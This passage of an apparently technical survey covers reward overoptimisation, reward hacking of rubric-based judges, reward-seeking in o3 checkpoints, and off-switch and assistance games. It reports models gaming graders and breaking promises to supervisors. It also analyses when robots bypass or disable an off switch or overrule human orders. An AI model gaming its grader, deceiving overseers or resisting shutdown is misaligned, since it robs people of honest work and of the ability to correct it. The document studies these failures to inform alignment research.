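Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models in 2022. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, stood in for the true objective. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised against a smaller model and tracked the gold model's score.

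They did this both by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses. If d is the square root of the KL-divergence from the starting model, the gold scores closely followed these curves:

Best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at 1 when d = 2 and falls back to zero when d = 4. The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the score peaks at about 150 samples and reaches zero at about 24 million. At 1,000 samples it would still be 0.95. Under this curve, sampling past the peak therefore lowers the gold score fairly slowly. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit on divergence, since each update starts from the already altered policy.

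The best-of-n curve, fitted on up to 1,000 samples, predicted the results at up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

The gold model took the whole response as input and always returned the same output for the same input. The experiment therefore isolates the reward model's errors from those that human raters would add.

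Overoptimisation also affects direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score. Correcting for response length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

### Rubrics scored by AI judges

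A written rubric is still a proxy reward. The judge may credit a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something that matters. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two failures separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models from different companies then checked the judge's decisions.

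Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit. The table gives the share of that credit, weighted by importance, that all three checkers rejected:

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The most common mistake was accepting a response that met only part of a criterion with several requirements. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

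A stronger judge didn't fix the flaws in the rubric, though. For the strong-judge medical run, the three frontier models preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they compared overall quality without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

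Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a reason for the decline that fits the theorem on omitted attributes. About 90% of the rubric weight was for including something in a response, and under 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. It is much easier to list what a good answer contains than every way an answer can go wrong. Their evidence is correlational, and the judges of overall quality were also AI models, so human readers might find a larger or smaller decline.

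Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately added a flaw to the reward, which let them see exactly when a policy began exploiting it. They added 0.5 to the judge's score whenever a response had an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or certain words, and separately recorded the score without the bonus. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start earlier when the feature already appeared more often in good responses than in bad ones.

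Training against a flawed judge can make a model worse than it was before training. When the judge gave a bonus for self-praise, training lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1. Training without the bonus raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4.

Some rubrics reward false claims. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked eleven language models to write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. One question asked for a single probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence included no prevention trials, but one criterion in the generated rubric gave full marks for answering 0.0%, as if the lack of trials meant that ivermectin had no effect. An answer that asserted 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the evidence gives no probability scored 36.

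An attacking model read each rubric and tried to write a dishonest answer that scored at least as high as the honest one. It succeeded on 8% to 26% of 150 questions, depending on which model had written the rubric. These rates are rough. On a harder set of 45 questions, changing only the setup for judging dishonesty moved the rate for the same answers from 33% to 76%. Rubrics written to match a careful statement of what the evidence supports were never exploited on that set, so it was possible to write rubrics for those questions that withstood the attack. A policy in training doesn't usually see the rubric, but it has many thousands of attempts to discover which answers score well.

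### Models that learn what the grader wants

A model can learn to work out what its grader rewards instead of stumbling on particular errors. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

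To separate them, the researchers changed what the model believed. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. For another copy, they swapped the two. Both copies then faced a coding task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and must break the promise to finish. The table shows how often the model broke it:

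| Checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 | Grader believed to reward completion | Grader believed to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended largely on what it predicted the grader would prefer. A test on falsifying logs showed a similar pattern. Other tests used neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 evaluations, the influence of the grader's predicted preferences grew on average over training, while results changed little for conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The growth was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

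These checkpoints come from a run without safety training, so the released o3 may behave differently. The effect may not occur in every model, either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it on the open model Olmo 3 by comparing checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. One hypothesis, from *Physics of RL*, is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

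Suppose a model trains on 100,000 episodes, split evenly across its environments. A habit that helps in only one environment can be useful in 10,000 episodes if there are 10 environments, but in only 100 if there are 1,000. Working out what the grader rewards can help in all 100,000 episodes, however many environments there are. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety in environments lets reward-seeking reasoning dominate even if it is very rare at the start.

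Adding environments is the natural way to expose an objective's omissions, as it was for Alice's robot and the lava, but it may also favour models that aim for whatever the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues add that new situations can't train this tendency away if the model correctly predicts what each new grader will reward.

### Which remedies help?

The standard protection against over-optimisation is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had drifted, regardless of the size of the penalty, so the penalty helped no more than stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

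The training score doesn't show when to stop training early. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with a weak judge, the judge's score kept rising almost to the end, long after the frontier models' scores had peaked. Their alternative measure needs no outside judge. The policy writes responses with the rubric in view, and the measure is how much less probable those responses are under the policy when it can't see the rubric. This difference was smallest within 100 steps of the true peak in every run. It can show that a policy has stopped learning to meet the rubric's criteria, but not that the criteria themselves are wrong.

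A developer can also limit how strongly the system selects for high scores. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top few per cent of options instead of taking the best one. In the earlier example with one misleading response in 1,000, picking from the top 1% gives an average true value of about 2.1, compared with −0.7 for the best of 1,000. The misleading responses are still in the top 1%, but they make up only a tenth of it.

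Ensembles, which combine several judges or reward models, help when their members make different mistakes. Three judges that each accept a false claim 10% of the time will all accept it 0.1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they all make the same errors. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak and strong judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, which suggests that errors overlap. Three frontier models together still favoured the worse responses when they all applied the same incomplete rubric.

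Adding the missing attribute to the reward works better, once someone has noticed it. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) take the harmonic mean of a response's rubric coverage and its precision, the share of its sentences that are both necessary and correct, so a high value on one can't make up for a low value on the other. With equal weights, coverage of 0.8 and precision of 0.2 give 0.32, while 0.6 on both gives 0.6. On medical questions, training with this reward instead of the usual one raised the model's win rate against its untrained version from 10.6% to 68.0%, with similar coverage. An AI model again judged the comparisons, and the new reward targets qualities that the judge was likely to look for.

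*Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead removes a random part of the rubric at every training step, which makes it harder for a policy to rely on a fixed template. But this method cannot add criteria that are missing from the full rubric.

New feedback during training can supply such criteria. Collecting all comparisons at the start had already caused problems for Christiano and colleagues' Pong agents. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that regular updates to the proxy can guarantee steady improvement if people always include the attributes that currently matter most and the system changes the world slowly enough between updates. The system must also never sacrifice an omitted attribute without gaining anything in return. Without that last assumption, the safest choice in the worst case is to switch the system off immediately.

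A system could also leave unchanged every attribute that the proxy omits. If the proxy values the included attributes correctly, any gain on it would then be a real gain, but the system would have to know which attributes to leave alone.

### Treating a rubric as evidence

A more conservative policy could doubt the rubric itself, as inverse reward design (IRD) doubts a written reward. In the ivermectin case, suppose the policy considers two possibilities. Either the rubric's scores are right, or its author wanted an answer faithful to the evidence, in which case the honest answer is worth, say, 90 and the invented probability nothing:

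| Answer | If the rubric is right | If the author wanted faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| "0.0%" | 100 | 0 |
| "The evidence gives no probability" | 36 | 90 |

A policy that maximises expected value gives the honest answer if it assigns a probability of more than about 42% to the author wanting faithfulness. A policy that minimises its largest possible loss gives the honest answer at any probability above zero, because the honest answer could lose 64 points and the other answer could lose 90. Neither rule would help if the policy did not account for the possibility that the author wants faithfulness.

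None of these rubric studies makes such an inference, and we know of no published work that applies IRD to a language model's rubrics. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, by Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), comes closest in technique. It compares a model's responses at successive stages of training and describes in plain language what the reward signal encourages. In one case, this revealed that the model had become more likely to discuss illegal acts. But the method does not infer what the reward's author wanted.

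Applying IRD would also require a change in how rubrics are written, as well as a new formula. IRD's central assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the setting they had in mind. The models in Qin and colleagues' study wrote each rubric from the question and the evidence alone, without seeing any answer it would reward, so the fact that a model wrote a rubric is little evidence that its results are good. For the assumption to hold, an author would have to see the responses each draft produces and revise the rubric until they looked right, which could mean a training run for every draft.

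## When does a machine that is unsure of its objective defer to people?

A policy that doubts its rubric can choose the safer answer, but it can also leave the choice to a person. This is deference: a person's decision, including a decision to stop, overrides the machine's own estimate of what is best. Stuart Russell has proposed three principles for building machines that would have a reason to defer. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, state them roughly as follows:

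1. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can.
2. At first, the machine doesn't know what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate evidence about them is what people do.

Assistance games, in which a person and a machine share one reward function that only the person knows at the start, satisfy all three by design. Inverse reward design (IRD) comes close, while RLHF departs further from them:

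| Method | Aims at people's preferences | Starts out uncertain | Learns from what people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRD | Yes, through the inferred objective | Yes | Yes, but only from the reward the designer wrote |
| Assistance game | Yes | Yes | Yes, for as long as the two interact |
| RLHF | Only through the reward model's score | Usually not, because training keeps one fitted score | Yes, from raters' comparisons |

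Uncertainty alone doesn't lead to deference. In the lava example, a robot that maximised expected reward behaved as if it were certain of the average weight on lava. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that this holds only if the robot can't learn anything more about its reward. When a person has an off switch, the robot can still learn about its reward from that person.

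### The off-switch game

The robot in this game is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to the person. It can act at once, which bypasses the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait while the person, who knows U, either lets it go ahead or presses the switch. The robot's payoff is the same as the person's, so it gains nothing just by staying on.

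Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 otherwise, and the person never errs:

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (80%) | If the action is bad (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | +10 | 0 | 8 |

Waiting is best because the person stops the action only when it is bad. The same reasoning works for any belief about U. A person who makes no errors lets the action go ahead only when U is positive, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). That is at least as high as the values of the other two choices, which are 0 and the average of U. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both.

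The result depends on why the switch goes off. If lightning triggered it half the time, regardless of the action's value, waiting would be worth 2, and the robot would do better to act at once.

People also make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e

This is more than 4 only if e is below 1/3. With a less reliable person, the robot should act at once, even though it has the same objective as the person.

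*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the calculation to any belief about U and to different error rates for good and bad actions. Waiting is better than acting when the losses the person prevents outweigh the gains the person blocks. In our example, waiting is worth 4.8 if the person blocks the good action 40% of the time but always stops the bad one, and 6.4 if the person always allows the good action but lets the bad one through 40% of the time. Blocking the good action lowers the value more here because the good action is so much more likely.

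Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that errors become rarer as the stakes rise. Their β measures irrationality, so a larger value means more mistakes. If β measures rationality, as in the earlier Boltzmann formulas, the rule becomes

P(the person lets the action go ahead) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU))

At β = 0.1, the person allows the good action 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time, so waiting is worth about 5.4. At β = 0.05, the figures are 62% and 27%, and waiting is worth 3.9, slightly less than acting.

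For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that

advantage of waiting = v × E[slope] − |m| × P(override)

The slope is how quickly the chance of approval rises with U. An override is a decision that differs from what the robot would have done on its own. If m = 1 and β = 1, waiting is better by about 0.2 when the standard deviation is 2, and worse by about 0.1 when it is 1. The robot's best guess is the same in both cases, but with the smaller standard deviation it is too sure of that guess to benefit from waiting for this person's decision.

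A machine can be right not to defer. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has a good idea of what it should do, and the toddler can't judge its driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

A designer could make the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies, but in simulations this reduced the value the robot produced, and the reduction was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

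### Why deference fades as the machine learns

Suppose the robot gathers more evidence and the probability that its action is bad falls:

| Probability of the bad case | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Waiting wins if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 8 − 12e | 33% |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5e | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01e | 0.2% |

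Once the robot is certain that the action is good, any chance of human error makes acting better.

An agent with a fixed reward function is certain about its objective from the start. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an impossibility result for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction and shutdown) in agents that only maximise expected reward. The result holds even if the agents are unsure what state the world is in. In the paper's setting, shutting down gives a reward of 0 forever, while tampering with the reward once replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the largest ordinary one. Uncertainty about the state of the world doesn't make shutdown attractive to such an agent, because it is still certain of its reward function.

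If a machine defers only because people know something it doesn't, it has no reason to defer once it has learned what they know. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute over it between MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, and CHAI, Russell's group at Berkeley.

The machine may also have a better way to learn than obeying. Suppose the robot in the first example could disable its switch, find out U by some other means, and then decide. It would get 8 regardless of the person's error rate e, compared with 8 − 12e for waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their game, in which the person at the switch is the only source of information.

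Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that a machine that has learned what people want should sometimes overrule their mistakes. Their robot receives an order at each step, infers the person's reward weights from all the orders so far, and takes the action that is best under its average estimate. If its model of the person is correct, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys, and does better if the person sometimes errs. Eventually it follows only the orders that are best. Its eventual advantage over the obedient robot is larger when the person is more error-prone, but it also takes longer to learn what that person wants.

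### When the machine is confident and wrong

The reply fails if the machine has the wrong model. Suppose the person errs 10% of the time and the action is bad 20% of the time, but the robot believes the action is bad only 1% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 8.9, so it acts. At the true rate of 20%, acting is worth 4 and waiting is worth 6.8.

The machine can also be uncertain about the wrong thing. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. Such an AI has a reason to ask people about colours but no reason to let them stop it from making paperclips.

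*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) works through a case with a programming error. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an earlier name for assistance games.) A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows which value is correct. But in one game in ten, the robot's reward function has a sign error, so the robot values the risky action at either 2 or 54.

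This robot is uncertain about the person's preferences and has the correct prior over the two cases, but it still takes the risky action whatever the person orders, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. This loses 50 in 5% of games, which is an average loss of 2.5 over all games. No game can earn more than 2, so the expected total is negative whatever the person does. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it.

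Another reply to the critics is that observation can't remove all of a robot's uncertainty. Alice's robot could watch her indefinitely on a map without lava and not learn how she feels about lava, so it would still have a reason to defer to her when it first encountered some. This reply holds only if lava is among the features the robot considers.

Missing features can make a robot disobey sensible orders. Suppose three routes take four, five and six minutes, and Alice orders the five-minute one because it is quiet. If the robot's only feature is duration, no weight makes the middle route better than both of the others, so the robot won't follow her order. With a feature for noise, some weights would make the quiet route best, so the robot could account for her choice.

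In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but did better than robots that always obeyed. This suggests giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

They also propose a check for missing features, using a robot that fits its weights to the orders alone, without a prior. The robot obeys its first ten orders and, for each one, calculates whether it would have obeyed if that had been the only order it had ever received. With the right features, it would obey nearly any sensible first order. If it often wouldn't have obeyed, it probably lacks a feature, and it obeys every order from then on. This improved performance when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

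Carey describes an error that the check would miss. Suppose the robot treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always carries out the bad one. Each time the person chooses the good one during the trial period, the robot appears to have predicted the choice perfectly. After the trial period, it carries out the bad one indefinitely.

Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes the machine the critics want instead, one that accepts that its whole method of learning from people may be wrong and so lets them observe and correct it. This doubt is hard to formalise because it isn't just another hypothesis to average over with the rest.

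### Deference as a rule

Developers can instead require a machine to defer regardless of what it believes. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026). Under the draft, models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when the article appeared, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

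In the off-switch game, a robot that follows such a rule always waits. If the action is bad 20% of the time and the person errs half the time, waiting is worth 2 and acting is worth 4, so the rule lowers the payoff by 2. But for the overconfident robot, which put the chance of a bad action at 1%, the rule would have raised the payoff by 2.8. The rule helps when the machine's confidence is misplaced, but hurts when there is good reason to rely on the machine's judgment over the person's.

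A hard-coded rule also improves the outcome of Carey's game. The person orders the safe action first and then a shutdown. A working robot follows the first order and earns 1. A faulty robot heads for the risky option but shuts down when it reaches the point where the switch works, earning 0. The average payoff is 0.9 with the rule and negative without it.

But the rule applies only once the robot is at a point where someone can order a shutdown. If another route avoids that point, the faulty robot takes it. Carey considers two ways to remove the incentive:

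- **A large reward for shutting down.** The robot then shuts down even when it is working properly, so the person gets nothing.
- **A reward equal to what the robot would have earned by carrying on.** This idea, called utility indifference, works if avoiding the switch costs the robot a little. It fails if avoiding the switch brings a small gain, such as being able to reuse the switch's parts.

Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately. It should work even if the prior, the reward function or the list of actions is wrong, and the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove it. Training a language model to follow a code of conduct offers a weaker guarantee, because it makes the model more likely to follow the code but can't ensure that it will.

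### When the person and the machine know different things

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop this assumption. In one example, an assistant has some code that is meant to delete files from the person's computer. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

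| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person has to decide without knowing the type of code. Running the code is worth an average of −1 with version 1.0 and 2 with version 2.0, so the person allows it only with version 2.0. The expected payoff across both versions is 1.

The best policy is for the assistant to run legacy code immediately and wait only when the code is modern, which raises the expected payoff to 1.75. The assistant still bypasses the off switch half the time, even though the person never errs and the assistant has the same goal as the person.

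If the assistant could tell the person what type of code it had, the person could allow only the two combinations that work. The expected payoff would be 2, and the assistant could always wait.

Garber and colleagues proved that always deferring is optimal for an assistant that knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't. If the person knows nothing relevant that the assistant doesn't, the assistant never needs to defer. Between these extremes, an optimal assistant may defer less often when the person has more information, when the assistant has less, or when the two can exchange a limited amount of information. Developers therefore can't assume that an AI system will defer more often to a better-informed overseer.

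The model still assumes that consulting the person loses no value, which Garber and colleagues say the original results require. In the first example, deferring to an error-free person is worth 4 more than acting, so the robot shouldn't wait if the delay loses more than that. When the probability of the bad case falls to 1%, acting is better if the delay loses more than 0.2.

*Human Control* (2023) gives sufficient conditions for an agent in an assistance game to shut down whenever an attentive person would certainly request it. These conditions include that the agent knows what the person has observed and that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown.

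In the signalling version of the game, Benavoli and colleagues model how the robot learns the person's preferences. The person sends the robot a set of comparisons, such as which of two risottos with different amounts of butter is better. The robot uses these to estimate the person's utility function and how uncertain that estimate is, and then acts, waits or does nothing. The person makes mistakes because similar options are hard to tell apart, whereas in Wängberg and colleagues' model a person who errs behaves like someone who wants the worse option.

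Benavoli and colleagues again find that the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's utility, and that the person has no incentive to send false comparisons. But honest comparisons tend to reduce the robot's uncertainty, so the data that makes it more useful can also weaken its reason to defer. They extend the analysis to messages that lower the sender's utility and to options that the person can't rank.

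### Assistance games

The off-switch game is a small assistance game with a single decision for the robot. Alan Fern and colleagues studied such games in 2014 as "hidden-goal" decision processes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the CIRL version in 2016. A general assistance game has states s, actions a_H for the person and a_R for the machine, and a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The parameter θ describes the goal, and only the person sees it. The two try to maximise the same expected total:

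E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, a_H,ₜ, a_R,ₜ; θ) ]

If we hold the person's policy fixed, the machine faces a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is a Markov decision process in which part of the state is hidden, in this case θ. The machine updates its belief about θ by Bayes' rule after each of the person's actions, then looks for the action with the highest value, where

value of an action = expected reward now + γ × expected value of the next state and belief

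A machine may get no immediate reward from asking a question, waiting or keeping an option open, but doing so can improve the belief that guides its later actions. The formula includes that benefit, so the machine needs no separate rule for when to ask. The person can also plan ahead and choose actions partly to inform the machine, whereas ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that the person acts as if alone.

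The machine's reward depends on θ, not on what the person says about the result, so deceiving the person doesn't directly increase the reward, whereas in RLHF it can.

Solving these games exactly is intractable in general, because the machine has to plan for every belief it might form. Earlier work mostly used small grids with at most about ten possible goals.

### AssistanceZero

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled assistance games up to a building task based on Minecraft. A person and an assistant build a house together on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, but only the person can see the plan. The task has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans and over 20,000 possible actions, though few actions are valid at any one time. Both players gain 1 point for each correct block placement or removal and lose 1 for each incorrect one.

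They first trained an assistant with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, but it learned to build almost nothing. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong and lost points, and the shared reward also varied with the simulated person's moves. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped a little, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might stop the person from acting to earn those points itself.

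AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go at a superhuman level by searching through possible sequences of moves. That search requires knowing the reward and the next state, which here depend on the hidden plan and the person's next action. AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network with four outputs, called heads:

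- **Policy:** which actions the assistant should consider.
- **Value:** how much reward to expect from the current position.
- **Goal:** the probability of each type of block at each location in the plan.
- **Human action:** what the person is likely to do next.

The search uses the goal predictions to estimate rewards and the human-action predictions to simulate the person's moves. A simulated person working alone completed 70.8% of a house using 200 block actions. The best PPO assistant raised completion to 74.1% and cut the person's actions to 191. AssistanceZero raised completion to 79.8%, cut the person's actions to 158, and built 27% of the house itself. Once trained, it did equally well without the search, so extra computation at test time doesn't explain its advantage.

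All this depends on a realistic model of the person, because an inaccurate model can mislead the machine about what people want. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models with real people's behaviour. Five people provided 18 recorded sessions, half of them with an expert human assistant. The table shows four of the models. A lower prediction error means the model gave higher probability to what people did when building alone.

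| Human model | Prediction error | House built alone in 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising (PPO) | 12.23 | 100% |
| Reward-maximising (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of recorded people | 1.89 | 71% |
| Imitation combined with search | 1.98 | 91% |
| Real people | – | 95% |

The reward-maximising models, one of which approximated Boltzmann-rational choice, built too quickly, predicted people poorly and produced the worst assistants. Pure imitation predicted individual actions best, but small errors accumulated and slowed the building. The researchers trained the final assistant with the combined model.

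They compared it with two other assistants. One learned to predict a person's next action, like a code-completion tool. The other started from that model and then learned to imitate the expert assistant, as in supervised fine-tuning of a language model.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
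| Imitates the expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero had an advantage in this test because it had trained with the same simulated person. The imitation assistant learned from only nine sessions of expert help, so more data might have narrowed the gap.

The study with real people is therefore better evidence. Sixteen participants each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in random order. On average, they rated the imitation assistant's helpfulness 1.7 on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the expert's 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When they removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others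 like them.

The study didn't include an RLHF assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that standard RLHF compares single responses, while many of the assistant's actions are single steps in some direction, which are hard to judge on their own. So the results show that assistance games can work on a large task, but not that they outperform RLHF. The study also didn't test whether the assistant would let someone switch it off.

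For language models, they suggest treating a whole conversation as the game. A second model would simulate the user, and a third would judge whether the assistant had completed the user's hidden task. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask clarifying questions.

### Learning to work together

AssistanceZero has no guarantee of how close it gets to the best possible teamwork. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) provides one for a simpler game played over many rounds. In each round, the person sees their current preference and acts. The assistant sees only that action and responds, and then both receive the same reward. The game is difficult because the two have to develop a shared code while also earning rewards.

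The number of possible policy pairs grows exponentially. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion. The new algorithms run in polynomial time and eventually earn, on average, at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair would have earned. The researchers proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

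Without prior coordination, the total shortfall from this 63% benchmark grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds. If the person and the assistant start with a shared way of translating the person's past actions into policies for the assistant, it grows roughly as √T. Cutting the average shortfall per round to a tenth then takes about 100 times as many rounds, instead of 10,000 times as many. Both results require the person to follow a particular learning algorithm and the assistant to see the reward after each round, and a developer cannot count on either condition.

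In some games, one action is enough to reveal the goal. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider a person and a robot who have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the person wants A, but the robot initially gives A only a 20% probability of being the goal.

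The person places a block at the side. A robot using ordinary IRL reasons that someone who wanted A would always do this, while someone who wanted B would do it half the time. Its belief in A therefore rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 33%

B still seems more likely, so the robot puts its block on top and builds the wrong shape. Placing the first block on top would also have ruled out A. Whenever the robot's initial belief in A is below one third, the person cannot get A, however rational the robot assumes the person to be.

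The proposed robot assumes that the person chooses actions to inform it. Someone who wanted B would start on top, since that makes the goal clear without losing any reward, so a block at the side must mean that the person wants A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that this reasoning gives an optimal solution whenever every goal has its own signal and signalling loses no reward. The computing time grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions available to each player.

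The method is less reliable if people don't choose their actions to signal what they want. Suppose the person wants A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time. If the person signals, the new robot always builds the right shape, while the ordinary robot succeeds 80% of the time. If the person instead starts at the side half the times they want B, the new robot mistakes those cases for A, and its success rate falls to 60%. The ordinary robot still succeeds 80% of the time because it always builds B.

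## Whose preferences are learned, and are preferences the right target?

An assistance game usually has one person in it. A reward model learns from many people at once, and they often disagree. Suppose a developer pools comparisons of two responses, A and B, from this population:

| Group | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 1 | 0 |
| 40% of people | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 0.6 | 4 |

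If everyone picks the response they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons. The reward model then scores A about 0.4 higher than B, and the policy shifts towards A, although B has a much higher average value.

The average assumes that a unit of value means the same for everyone. People's choices can't confirm this, because each person's utility function has an arbitrary zero and unit. If we divide the minority's numbers by ten, they describe the same preferences, but B's average falls to 0.4 and A comes out ahead. With either method, the developer has to decide how to weight people's preferences. Counting comparisons gives every answer equal weight, while averaging gives more weight to people with more at stake and requires a way to identify them.

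Raters' mistakes provide little of that information. With β = 1, the majority would pick A 73% of the time and the minority would almost always pick B, so B would win 56% of the comparisons. But the minority's answers would be almost the same if they valued B at 1,000. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that win rates can't reliably identify the response with the highest average value, even when there are only two, unless the chance of picking a response rises linearly with the gap in value.

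### What pooled comparisons compute

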